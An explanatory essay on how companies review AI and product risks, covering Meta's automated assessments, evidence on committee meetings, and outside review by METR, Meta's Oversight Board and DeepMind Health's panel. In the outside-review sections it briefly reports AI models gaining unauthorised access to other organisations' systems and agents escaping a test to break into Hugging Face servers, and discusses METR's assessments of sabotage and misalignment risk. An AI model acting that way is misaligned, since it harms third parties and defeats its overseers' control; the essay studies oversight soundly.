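Meta has gone further and given much of the sorting to AI. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported on internal documents describing a plan to automate up to 90% of the company's risk assessments. Previously, human assessors had to approve an update before it reached billions of users. Under the new system, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an "instant decision" listing the risks and what the team had to do about them. The team itself would confirm it had met those requirements. People would still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk,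 but no longer by default.

Meta told Allyn and Bond that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that it audited those decisions. But the documents showed that it was also considering automation for sensitive subjects, including AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, said that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". He pointed out that product managers are not privacy experts and that the company judges them partly on how fast they launch products.

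Meta's own later account is more reassuring. Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that the company conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. AI does the first review in most cases, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact cases. The system also scans proposals and code during development, so it can flag problems before testing begins. Protti gave no figures for how many problems the system catches or misses, or for the share of cases that a person checks.

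If Meta conducted 20,000 reviews a year and people handled only a tenth of them, they would still have eight to do every working day.

EPIC's *Does Meta care about user safety?*, a critique from an American privacy group, argues that AI can't assess such risks accurately because the reviewer has to understand who will use a product and in what setting. AI models are improving fast, so this objection may not last. Krieger's point about incentives will last longer, because even a very good model relies on a questionnaire filled in by people who want to launch the product, and they can leave out awkward facts.

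### Do frequent meetings help?

Hadley and colleagues inferred that frequent meetings are not a sign of success, but they had no data on which boards succeeded and studied none with regular weekly meetings. Their study therefore could not show whether meeting weekly works better or worse.

Some of the boards with no regular schedule could still stop a project, so a company shouldn't reject written review on the grounds that only a committee that meets regularly can do so.

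The nearest measured evidence comes from audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's accounts. *Audit Committee Characteristics and Restatements* (Abbott, Parker and Peters, 2004) examined 88 cases from 1991 to 1999 in which a company had to correct its published annual results, with no allegation of fraud, and compared these companies with others of similar size in the same industry. Companies with more active audit committees were less likely to have made such a correction, as were those whose committees were independent or included a financial expert.

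Later reviews measured different outcomes and got different results. *Audit committee effectiveness, audit quality and earnings management*, which combined 58 studies, found that companies whose audit committees met more often did less earnings management, the practice of adjusting accounts to make profits look better or steadier. Altin (2024), in *Audit committee characteristics and firm performance*, combined studies from several countries and found that the number of meetings had no significant effect on company performance. Both could be right, because an audit committee's job is to keep the accounts honest, and honest accounts don't necessarily raise profits. Profit would be an even worse test of an ethics committee, since a good one will sometimes cost the company money.

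Research on full boards of directors shows why such comparisons are hard to interpret. Vafeas (1999), in *Board meeting frequency and firm performance*, studied 307 companies from 1990 to 1994 and found that those whose boards met more often had lower market values. Boards were meeting more after their share prices fell, so the meetings had not caused the low values. Companies' operating performance then improved after years with unusually many board meetings. The extra meetings may have helped, but companies often do better after a terrible year anyway.

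*Economic Determinants of Audit Committee Composition and Activity* (Klein, 1998) found that the membership and activity of audit committees, too, seemed to reflect how much monitoring a company needed and how likely it was to be sued.

The same thing could easily mislead a researcher who studied ethics committees. Suppose monthly meetings cut any company's risk of a scandal by a quarter. Careful companies, with a 4% risk each year, feel safe and meet quarterly. Reckless ones, with a 20% risk, meet monthly, which lowers their risk to 15%. The researcher would find that scandals were far more common at the companies that met monthly, and might conclude that monthly meetings were useless or harmful.

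Counting meetings is also a crude way to measure effort. *The changing nature of corporate board activity* treats the count as a good guide to changes within one company, where the size of the board changes slowly, but warns that comparisons between companies may also need to consider how many people attend. The count would also understate the effort of an ethics committee that does most of its work in writing.

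The audit research gives some reason to think that a committee that rarely meets will do its job badly, but no basis for choosing between monthly and weekly meetings at a technology company. Audit committees check accounts that companies publish on a fixed timetable, using detailed accounting standards, and a later correction shows that someone made a mistake. An ethics committee reviews products that arrive all year, has no comparable standards, and may never learn that it was wrong.

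### Before the design is fixed

A committee can meet every week and still see each product too late. If it hears about the invented phone feature that looks for early signs of dementia in the way people type while the feature is still an idea, it could suggest an optional memory test instead, and the team would lose a few days' work. A week before launch, the team has already collected typing data and trained a model on it, so the committee can do little more than reword the warning or make it appear less often. After launch, the committee can find out how many healthy people spent months worrying, but it is too late to spare them that worry.

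*AI LEGO* (2025) notes that tools for responsible AI tend to reveal problems after a team has chosen its data and defined the task, when both are hard to change. *Making the Right Thing* (2025) observes that much of the field has put more effort into improving existing systems than into asking which systems a company should build.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. In many of them, staff had to fit their evaluations into product teams' timetables, which left unrealistically little time and often led to only superficial checks for bias. Companies usually brought in users after finalising the main features, so users could report faults but had little say in the design. However, studies from 2024 and 2025 describe many teams checking for bias as they first define a problem.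 Most of the evidence comes from interviews, and only two of the 161 papers included controlled experiments. The case for early review is therefore based on reasoning and on what staff say, and nobody has measured how much harm it prevents.

Some of the staff Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had adapted to late reviews. One, who said that product teams nearly always thought about responsible AI at the very end, concentrated on fixes that were still possible then and spent less time recommending new data. Such fixes can cause other problems. Before public demonstrations of some major products, one company introduced a list of blocked terms across all its systems, which broke other systems.

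Reviews are hard to time partly because product teams work fast. According to Ahlawat and colleagues, teams' goals typically covered two weeks to three months. If a committee meets quarterly, a proposal waits about six weeks on average, long enough for a team with two-week goals to complete three of them. One manager tried to track launch dates but found that teams sometimes kept them secret, so a committee may not hear about an idea in time to review it early.

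One way to ensure early review is to make funding depend on it, as Stanford did. *ESR* (2021), which describes Stanford's scheme, presents it as a way to get researchers to reflect early in a project.

Early review has drawbacks too. Companies have far more ideas than products, so a committee that examined every idea would waste much of its time on things nobody was going to build. Early plans are also vague, and they change. Axon's board spent more than a year on a plan for police drones, and the company then announced drones for schools. Members who help shape a product may also become attached to it, so it would be sensible for different members to lead the review before launch.

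### Launch and afterwards

The decision to release a product should still get a separate review, because the committee can't examine what the team actually built until then. Schuett and colleagues call deployment a decisive moment for risks from accidents and misuse. They also describe staged release, in which a company releases a smaller AI model first and larger ones only if it sees no meaningful misuse. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early language model, although the approach has had critics.

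A preview does something similar for a product. Microsoft says the team behind Browse with Copilot, which carries out tasks on the web, tested it with realistic attacks and added several layers of protection. The team then launched it as a preview and collected feedback from users. A preview can help a company find problems that its own testers didn't think of, while fewer people are exposed to them.

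Review after launch matters more for AI agents than for ordinary software, because an agent can encounter new websites, tools and instructions every day. In September 2026, IT Brief UK reported Microsoft's view that agents need more continuous oversight than a single review before release, because their risks can change as they interact with users and other systems. An approval can also go out of date when the company replaces a product's underlying model. Some of the health and finance organisations in the study by Hadley and colleagues already measured the share of their tools that had completed a quarterly or annual check after deployment. Seven of the 17 interviewees said such monitoring was a challenge.

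The hypothetical committee would have time for all three reviews of its 24 riskiest projects. If it spent 15 minutes on each idea, 30 minutes before launch and 15 minutes a few months after launch, it would need 24 hours a year, or one two-hour meeting a month. It could also call a project back early if complaints rose or the company changed the model.

### The cost of delay

The obvious objection to these reviews is that they delay useful products. Suppose six of the company's 120 proposals are harmful. A committee that held every proposal for two weeks would delay 114 harmless products to catch at most six harmful ones. One of the 114 might be an app that reads medicine labels aloud to blind people, for whom two weeks without it would be a real loss. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, told Allyn and Bond that a company that wants both speed and quality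 will need more AI in its reviews, because "humans can only do so much in a period of time". She added that people should still check the systems.

Good triage answers much of this objection. If it sends 24 proposals to the committee, including all six harmful ones, only 18 harmless products have to wait. Early review may not delay even those 18, because engineers can work on other parts of a product during the review. It can also save time, since changing a plan is usually quicker than rebuilding a finished feature. One former Meta employee thought faster assessments might be "self-defeating" for the company, because outside scrutiny of its new products regularly finds problems the company should have taken more seriously.

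Some ethics workers accept that a company can't find every problem in advance. One worker interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues supported an employer's decision to market a new technology as very experimental, which made it easier to release because everyone expected mistakes. Others negotiated fixes over several releases instead of demanding them all before the first. This is reasonable when the company can quickly undo the harm. If a tool that summarises meetings leaves out a decision, somebody will probably notice and correct the notes. But a later update won't help a vulnerable teenager whom a chatbot has encouraged to hurt himself.

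The committee's deadlines could also depend on whether a product's effects can be reversed. China's rules generally give a committee 30 days to decide, which is longer than some product teams take to reach a goal. For products whose effects it can reverse, a company could promise an answer within a week and let the team go ahead if the committee misses the deadline. A product that could do permanent harm would have to wait for the committee's decision, however late, which would give executives a reason to staff the committee adequately.

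## When does outside review of an internal committee add value?

Outside review is most useful when a mistake would be serious, the evidence is secret and the company badly wants a particular answer. It achieves little unless the reviewers can see and understand the evidence, and can either publish their findings or take them to somebody who has to respond. No study appears to have compared products that had outside review with similar products that did not, so what is known about its effects comes from a few well-documented cases. The reviewers in these cases found useful information, but none could stop the company from making its largest decisions without involving them.

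### What outsiders can add

Outsiders can notice a mistake that everyone inside has missed. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI. In May 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). Part of Anthropic's evidence was a small survey about how people used the model. The reviewers found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one. This is a small mistake, but people who already expect a negative answer could easily overlook it.

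Sometimes the prospect of an outside review adds value by itself. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff who were assembling records in August for METR, an outside organisation, came across a set that the company's own search had missed, and it contained a fourth case. Anthropic might not have looked at those records again if it had not been preparing to send them to an outsider.

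Outsiders can also make a company's account more believable and press managers to act, but a review that does one doesn't always do the other. A chief executive may fix a product after reading a private report, but the public would have no more reason to trust the company. A published report endorsing a product may reassure the public without leading the company to change anything.

Outside review adds value when it finds a problem the committee missed and someone acts on the finding. Suppose a committee approves a chatbot for children after tests that used only adults' conversations. A reviewer can't discover this from a two-page summary. They need access to the tests and enough knowledge of testing to notice that children's conversations are missing. The finding must then reach someone who will act on it. That could be a director who must reply in writing or, if the reviewer can publish,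 a regulator, a journalist or a worried parent.

Moderate weaknesses at each step can leave most mistakes uncorrected. If the reviewer has a 70% chance of seeing the relevant evidence, a 70% chance of then recognising the problem and a 50% chance of then getting the company to fix it, about a quarter of such mistakes get corrected. Hiring a more intelligent reviewer would raise only the second of these chances.

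### Where METR agreed with Anthropic, and why

Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models are safe enough to use. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes one released in October 2025 with two reviews attached, an internal one by two Anthropic employees and an outside one by METR. METR's reviewers saw the unredacted report and a draft of the internal review, and interviewed staff (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). Anthropic revised its report and the internal review during the process. METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have held up against a company that tried to game the review.

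METR has since reviewed several more reports. It usually agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but disputes the argument for it, as it did in three reviews from 2026.

| Review | What METR could see | Where it agreed | Where it differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May: automated research | The report and some non-public material | Catastrophic risk was very low | The report's evidence did not establish this |
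| October: misalignment | Anthropic's internal version of the report, and nothing else | Catastrophic risk was probably low | The reason was the models' limited abilities more than Anthropic's precautions |
| November: automated research | A private version of the report and extensive non-public data | Catastrophic risk was low | The models may already have crossed a warning threshold |

In the May review, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests of the model. If an internal committee had simply recorded "risk is low, approved", its record would not have shown whether the original evidence supported that conclusion. This matters because a company that was right only by luck may reach the wrong conclusion about its next model.

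The October review dealt with misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), all of METR, write in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their best guess, like Anthropic's, was that the risk of catastrophe was low. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

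A company that believes its safeguards keep people safe can release a more capable model and expect the same protection. But if people are safe mostly because current models aren't capable enough to harm them, that protection shrinks with every improvement. Two reviewers who agree that a product is safe today can therefore give the company opposite advice about next year if they disagree about why it is safe.

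Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even an outside expert could not have learned this from the published report alone.

On 5 November METR published two documents based on much deeper access. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also thought Anthropic's report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice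 as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The timing suggests that METR may have changed minds at Anthropic, but doesn't prove it. Anthropic based its statement on expectations about future models rather than observations of current ones, so it did not concede METR's point about July.

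### What the public could not see

Anthropic could veto publication of the October 2026 review or remove any passage. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after its comments. For the November assessment, Anthropic could remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Anthropic had far more to remove from the November review than from the October one because the November reviewers had seen extensive internal data, while the October reviewers had seen only a report. The difference does not mean that Anthropic had become more secretive. A company that lets reviewers see everything will usually want to remove some of it from their review, so a company can more easily say it removed nothing if it shows them very little.

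According to METR, Anthropic's stated reason was to stop rival developers from using its secrets to speed up their own work. That aim is reasonable, but it also protects Anthropic's business, and readers can't tell how much each motive mattered. METR limited the damage with a right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. It used that right by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

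A few weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of an incident at OpenAI, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that readers can form their own views. Outside scientists can then join the debate, other companies can copy methods that work, and everyone can see which reviewers are good. A company would also find it much harder to hire a friendly reviewer. The November assessment did not meet this demanding standard, because readers had to trust METR's judgment on the evidence that mattered most.

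Cotra also doubts that "verifying" companies' safety claims is yet the right goal, because most of the claims are too vague to verify. An accountant can check a company's profits against detailed rules, but nobody has comparable rules for deciding whether an AI model is safe enough, let alone whether a product is ethical. A reviewer who produces new evidence is therefore more useful than one who only confirms that the committee met and wrote minutes.

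Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic says it cannot veto their findings. Anthropic can still require redactions within categories fixed in advance, and it decides what belongs in each category. A neutral third person could settle disputes about what belongs, much as a judge may read a secret document before deciding whether a court should see it.

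### Will employees talk to the reviewers?

Outside reviewers who have access to documents also need the staff who can explain them to feel safe speaking. In October 2026, OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, raised the concern that staff might be afraid to speak.

OpenAI had brought in METR that summer to investigate how its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak wrote that he was told he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him more details. Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

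OpenAI disputes this. It said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what the researchers had disclosed. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

Outsiders can't settle who is right from these statements. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, even to a reviewer it invited. But colleagues of the three can become more cautious without knowing who is right. The researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had already discouraged open disagreement. An engineer who is unsure whether a document is safe to share with a reviewer will probably withhold it.

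Clear rules would help both sides. Before a review starts, the company could list in writing what staff may not share and promise that they may discuss everything else. If it later wants to dismiss an employee over contact with a reviewer, someone outside management could examine the evidence first. The reviewers could also report how many interviews they requested and how many the company refused.

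### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has more formal power than METR, but over a much narrower subject. It reviews decisions Meta's staff and systems have made to leave up or take down particular posts under the company's rules. It began hearing cases in October 2020.

Meta pays for the Oversight Board through a trust, so managers can't cut its budget whenever they dislike a decision. The company committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. It chose the first four co-chairs, then chose the other founding members with them. The board later took over the search for new members, and the trustees formally appoint them. Members serve three-year terms, and the trustees may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a content decision.

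Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's decision on a case unless doing so would break the law. The board's recommendations about Meta's wider policies are only advice, but the company has to answer them publicly within 60 days. A decision about one post affects few people by itself, and the board decides few cases. In 2023 users submitted nearly 400,000 appeals, and the board issued just over 50 decisions. Most of its influence therefore depends on its policy recommendations, which Meta is free to reject.

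In the best-known case of outside review, Facebook's Oversight Board examined the company's indefinite suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. That May, the board upheld the suspension but objected that Facebook's rules did not provide for indefinite suspensions, and it gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty. Facebook settled on two years and published rules for suspending public figures during unrest. The people who made the original decision were under enormous pressure and had no reason to point out that they had invented the penalty.

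The same case shows how a company can weaken a reviewer by omitting information. When Facebook referred the case, it did not mention cross-check, a system that gave posts by prominent users extra review before anyone removed them. It told the board about the system only when the board asked, and gave incomplete information. After the *Wall Street Journal* reported on the scale of cross-check in September 2021, the board complained that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming". The board had money, prominent members and binding power, but it still relied on Facebook to answer its questions fully.

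By late 2025 the board had made more than 300 recommendations, and it counted about three-quarters of them as implemented by Meta or in progress. Some have led to real changes, such as Meta telling people more often which rule they have broken. But "progress" can mean a finished change or a plan for one. The board also keeps a category for recommendations that Meta says it has carried out, or was already following, without publishing proof. A request to reword a notice also counts the same as a request to rebuild a system.

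Meta made its largest policy change in years without first asking its Oversight Board. On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech. In April, when the new rules were already in force, the board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and for not saying publicly what it had done beforehand, if anything, to assess their effects on human rights. The board can overturn Meta's decision on a post, but Meta can still change the rule behind that decision. Axon's first board faced a similar problem when the company announced drones for schools.

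### DeepMind Health's reviewers

The reviewers of DeepMind Health had much less money and no binding power, but they could look at almost anything the unit did. DeepMind set up the panel in 2016 to scrutinise its work with British hospitals. The nine original members were unpaid and included Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament who chaired the panel, and Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*. They could question staff, commission their own investigations and publish an annual report.

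DeepMind gave the panel a budget of £50,000 for the first year. At £1,000 a day, that would buy 50 days of a specialist's time, which is enough for one or two careful investigations but not for a permanent staff. The panel spent part of it on security specialists, who tested DeepMind's systems and found no major weaknesses, and part on legal advice about the company's agreements with hospitals. These were sensible uses of the money, because a panel of prominent people needs specialists to test software and interpret data protection law.

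The panel was set up too late to review the decision that most needed it. In 2015 the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, agreed to give DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind used them to test Streams, an app that warns clinicians about sudden kidney damage. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the Royal Free had not complied with the law when it handed over the records. In its first report, published two days later, the panel said DeepMind should have done more to involve patients and the public.

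In its second report, in June 2018, the panel warned that DeepMind could gain excessive monopoly power in healthcare. It also asked for more clarity about how DeepMind Health would make money and how it related to Alphabet, Google's parent company. An internal committee would have found these concerns hard to raise, because its members could have spent years improving Streams without anyone asking them whether their employer was becoming too powerful.

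DeepMind partly answered the panel's question about Alphabet that November, when it announced that the Streams team would move to Google. The question was now urgent, but DeepMind also ended the panel, explaining that a structure for a British unit was unlikely to suit a global one. Critics recalled earlier promises that DeepMind would keep patients' data separate from Google's products.

DeepMind might have had good reasons to reorganise, and a panel designed for a few British hospitals may not have suited a worldwide health business. But the company could have kept the reviewers for another year to examine the reorganisation. A contract guaranteeing the panel's budget and right to publish for a fixed term, whatever happened to the health unit, would have prevented the gap in outside review.

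The three arrangements had different gaps:

| | METR at Anthropic, November 2026 | Meta's Oversight Board | DeepMind Health's panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Extensive internal data | What Meta supplies, plus research and public comments | Staff interviews and commissioned tests |
| Relevant skill | Specialists in AI risk | Mostly law, human rights and journalism | Health, technology and policy; hired specialists for the rest |
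| Publication | Yes, with redactions | Yes | Yes, once a year |
| Must the company act? | No | On individual cases; it must also answer recommendations | No |
| What it could not prevent | The loss of most key evidence from the public version | The rule changes of January 2025 | Its own abolition |

### Who should choose and pay the reviewers?

All three companies chose their first reviewers. A reviewer who wants to be invited back may soften the findings. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran one of the best tests of this in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. In the experiment, published in 2013, they assigned auditors at random to about half of 473 plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the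 pollution limit. Those plants also began to pollute less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Pollution is also easier to re-measure than the quality of an ethical judgment. But auditors who had passed dirty factories reported far more honestly once their income stopped depending on the factory, which suggests that their earlier misreporting came more from that dependence than from a lack of skill.

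Reviewers can depend on a company without taking a fee. METR acknowledges on its website that AI companies have given it access to their models and tokens, the units in which companies measure and charge for a model's use. It could hardly study the newest models without this access. Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. A reviewer whose research would stop if the company withdrew its cooperation doesn't easily meet the second requirement.

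Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture is too large to need Anthropic's money, but in December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to bring Anthropic's models to Accenture's business clients. This gives Accenture some reason not to embarrass Anthropic.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concluded that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many people with such ties, since an accountant who had lived with or dated somebody at the audited company would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also thought that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it.

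The point about authority is correct and serious. Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee, but the government sends those examiners and a bank can't ask them to leave. The point about friendship is harder to judge. Gyges wrote in September, before METR published two critical reviews. In one, METR called Anthropic's evidence far from adequate, and in the other it disputed Anthropic's account of a threshold. Friends can criticise each other, and METR might have gone further if it had no ties to Anthropic, but an organisation that existed to flatter Anthropic would not have published these reviews.

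Strict independence rules can also exclude qualified reviewers. Few people understand the newest AI systems, and many who do have worked at the companies that build them or know people who work there. A rule that excluded everyone with a friend at Anthropic might leave reviewers who are independent but unable to follow the evidence. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warned that reviewers need expertise suited to the system and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. For most companies, it is more practical to accept some ties, publish them and replace reviewers after a few years.

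Someone other than the company could also choose the reviewers. In China, a government department assembles the experts who reconsider a committee's approval of high-risk work. Several companies could instead pay into a fund that assigns reviewers to them, roughly as in Gujarat. Anthropic has set a target date of 15 December 2026 for its own proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who would pay them.

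### What outside review can cost

A review takes staff away from other work, and several reviews may cover the same ground. Within about two years, the regulator investigated Streams, the panel inquired into it, and a law firm commissioned by the Royal Free audited it. These reviews examined different questions, but the same few people at the hospital and at DeepMind probably had to explain the same app several times. A common method can reduce this repetition. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a single assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Reviewing companies together also makes it easier to see which one is unusual.

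A less visible drawback of outside review is that the internal committee may become less careful because it expects somebody else to check. Suppose a committee sees 20 serious flaws in a year and catches 16. Outsiders then review its approvals and catch half of what it missed, so two flaws get through instead of four. But if the committee catches only 12 because it is relying on the outsiders, and they still catch half of the remaining eight, four flaws get through, as many as before the company hired them.

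Nobody has measured how often outside review makes ethics committee members less careful. It seems most likely when outsiders check everything, because each member can then assume that a mistake will come to light. If outsiders instead examined a random sample and published how many flaws the committee missed, a careless approval would be more embarrassing. Confidentiality makes carelessness more likely, since a committee has less to fear from a report that no one outside will read.

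Outside review can also give a company credibility it has not earned. The public may remember that "independent experts" examined a product and forget that the experts saw only one chapter of a report or disagreed with half of it. A reviewer can reduce this risk by stating at the top of its review what it could see and what the company could remove, as METR does. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the updated version of its May review, makes clear that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold some of its evidence.

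### When is it worth paying for?

Suppose an outside review costs $500,000, and there is a 1% chance that the committee has approved a product that will do $200 million of harm. If the reviewer has a one-in-four chance of getting such a mistake corrected, the review prevents $500,000 of harm on average, which just covers its cost. With the same odds, reviewing a product that could do at most $1 million of harm would be worth about $2,500. These figures are invented, and many harms have no sensible price, but they illustrate why outside review should be kept for the small number of products with a great deal at stake.

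The case for outside review is strongest when the harm would be irreversible, such as a suicide encouraged by a chatbot, or when a chief executive badly wants the product, because employees then have most to lose by objecting. It is also strong when the evidence has to stay secret, because the public can test a photo filter but will never see the internal data behind a claim about an unreleased AI model. A company that has approved hundreds of products and refused almost none could also use an outsider, at least to find out whether its teams are unusually careful or its committee isn't scrutinizing products closely enough.

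Many companies should improve their internal committee before paying for outside review. Outside reviewers can't assess decisions that nobody wrote down. If the committee hears about products a week before launch, an outside report will arrive even later, and the money would be better spent on earlier meetings. When a committee handles hundreds of routine cases, adding a clinician it lacks or improving its questionnaire matters more than an annual visit from outside experts.

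The value of outside review also depends on how the committee has failed. If it keeps missing problems, outsiders with different training may see them. If it finds problems but managers overrule it, as New Mexico alleges happened to Meta's child safety staff, an outside expert who privately reaches the same conclusion will add little. The company should then give the committee the power to delay a launch. If managers refuse, an outsider who can publish is worth having, because the committee's warnings would reach people outside the company.
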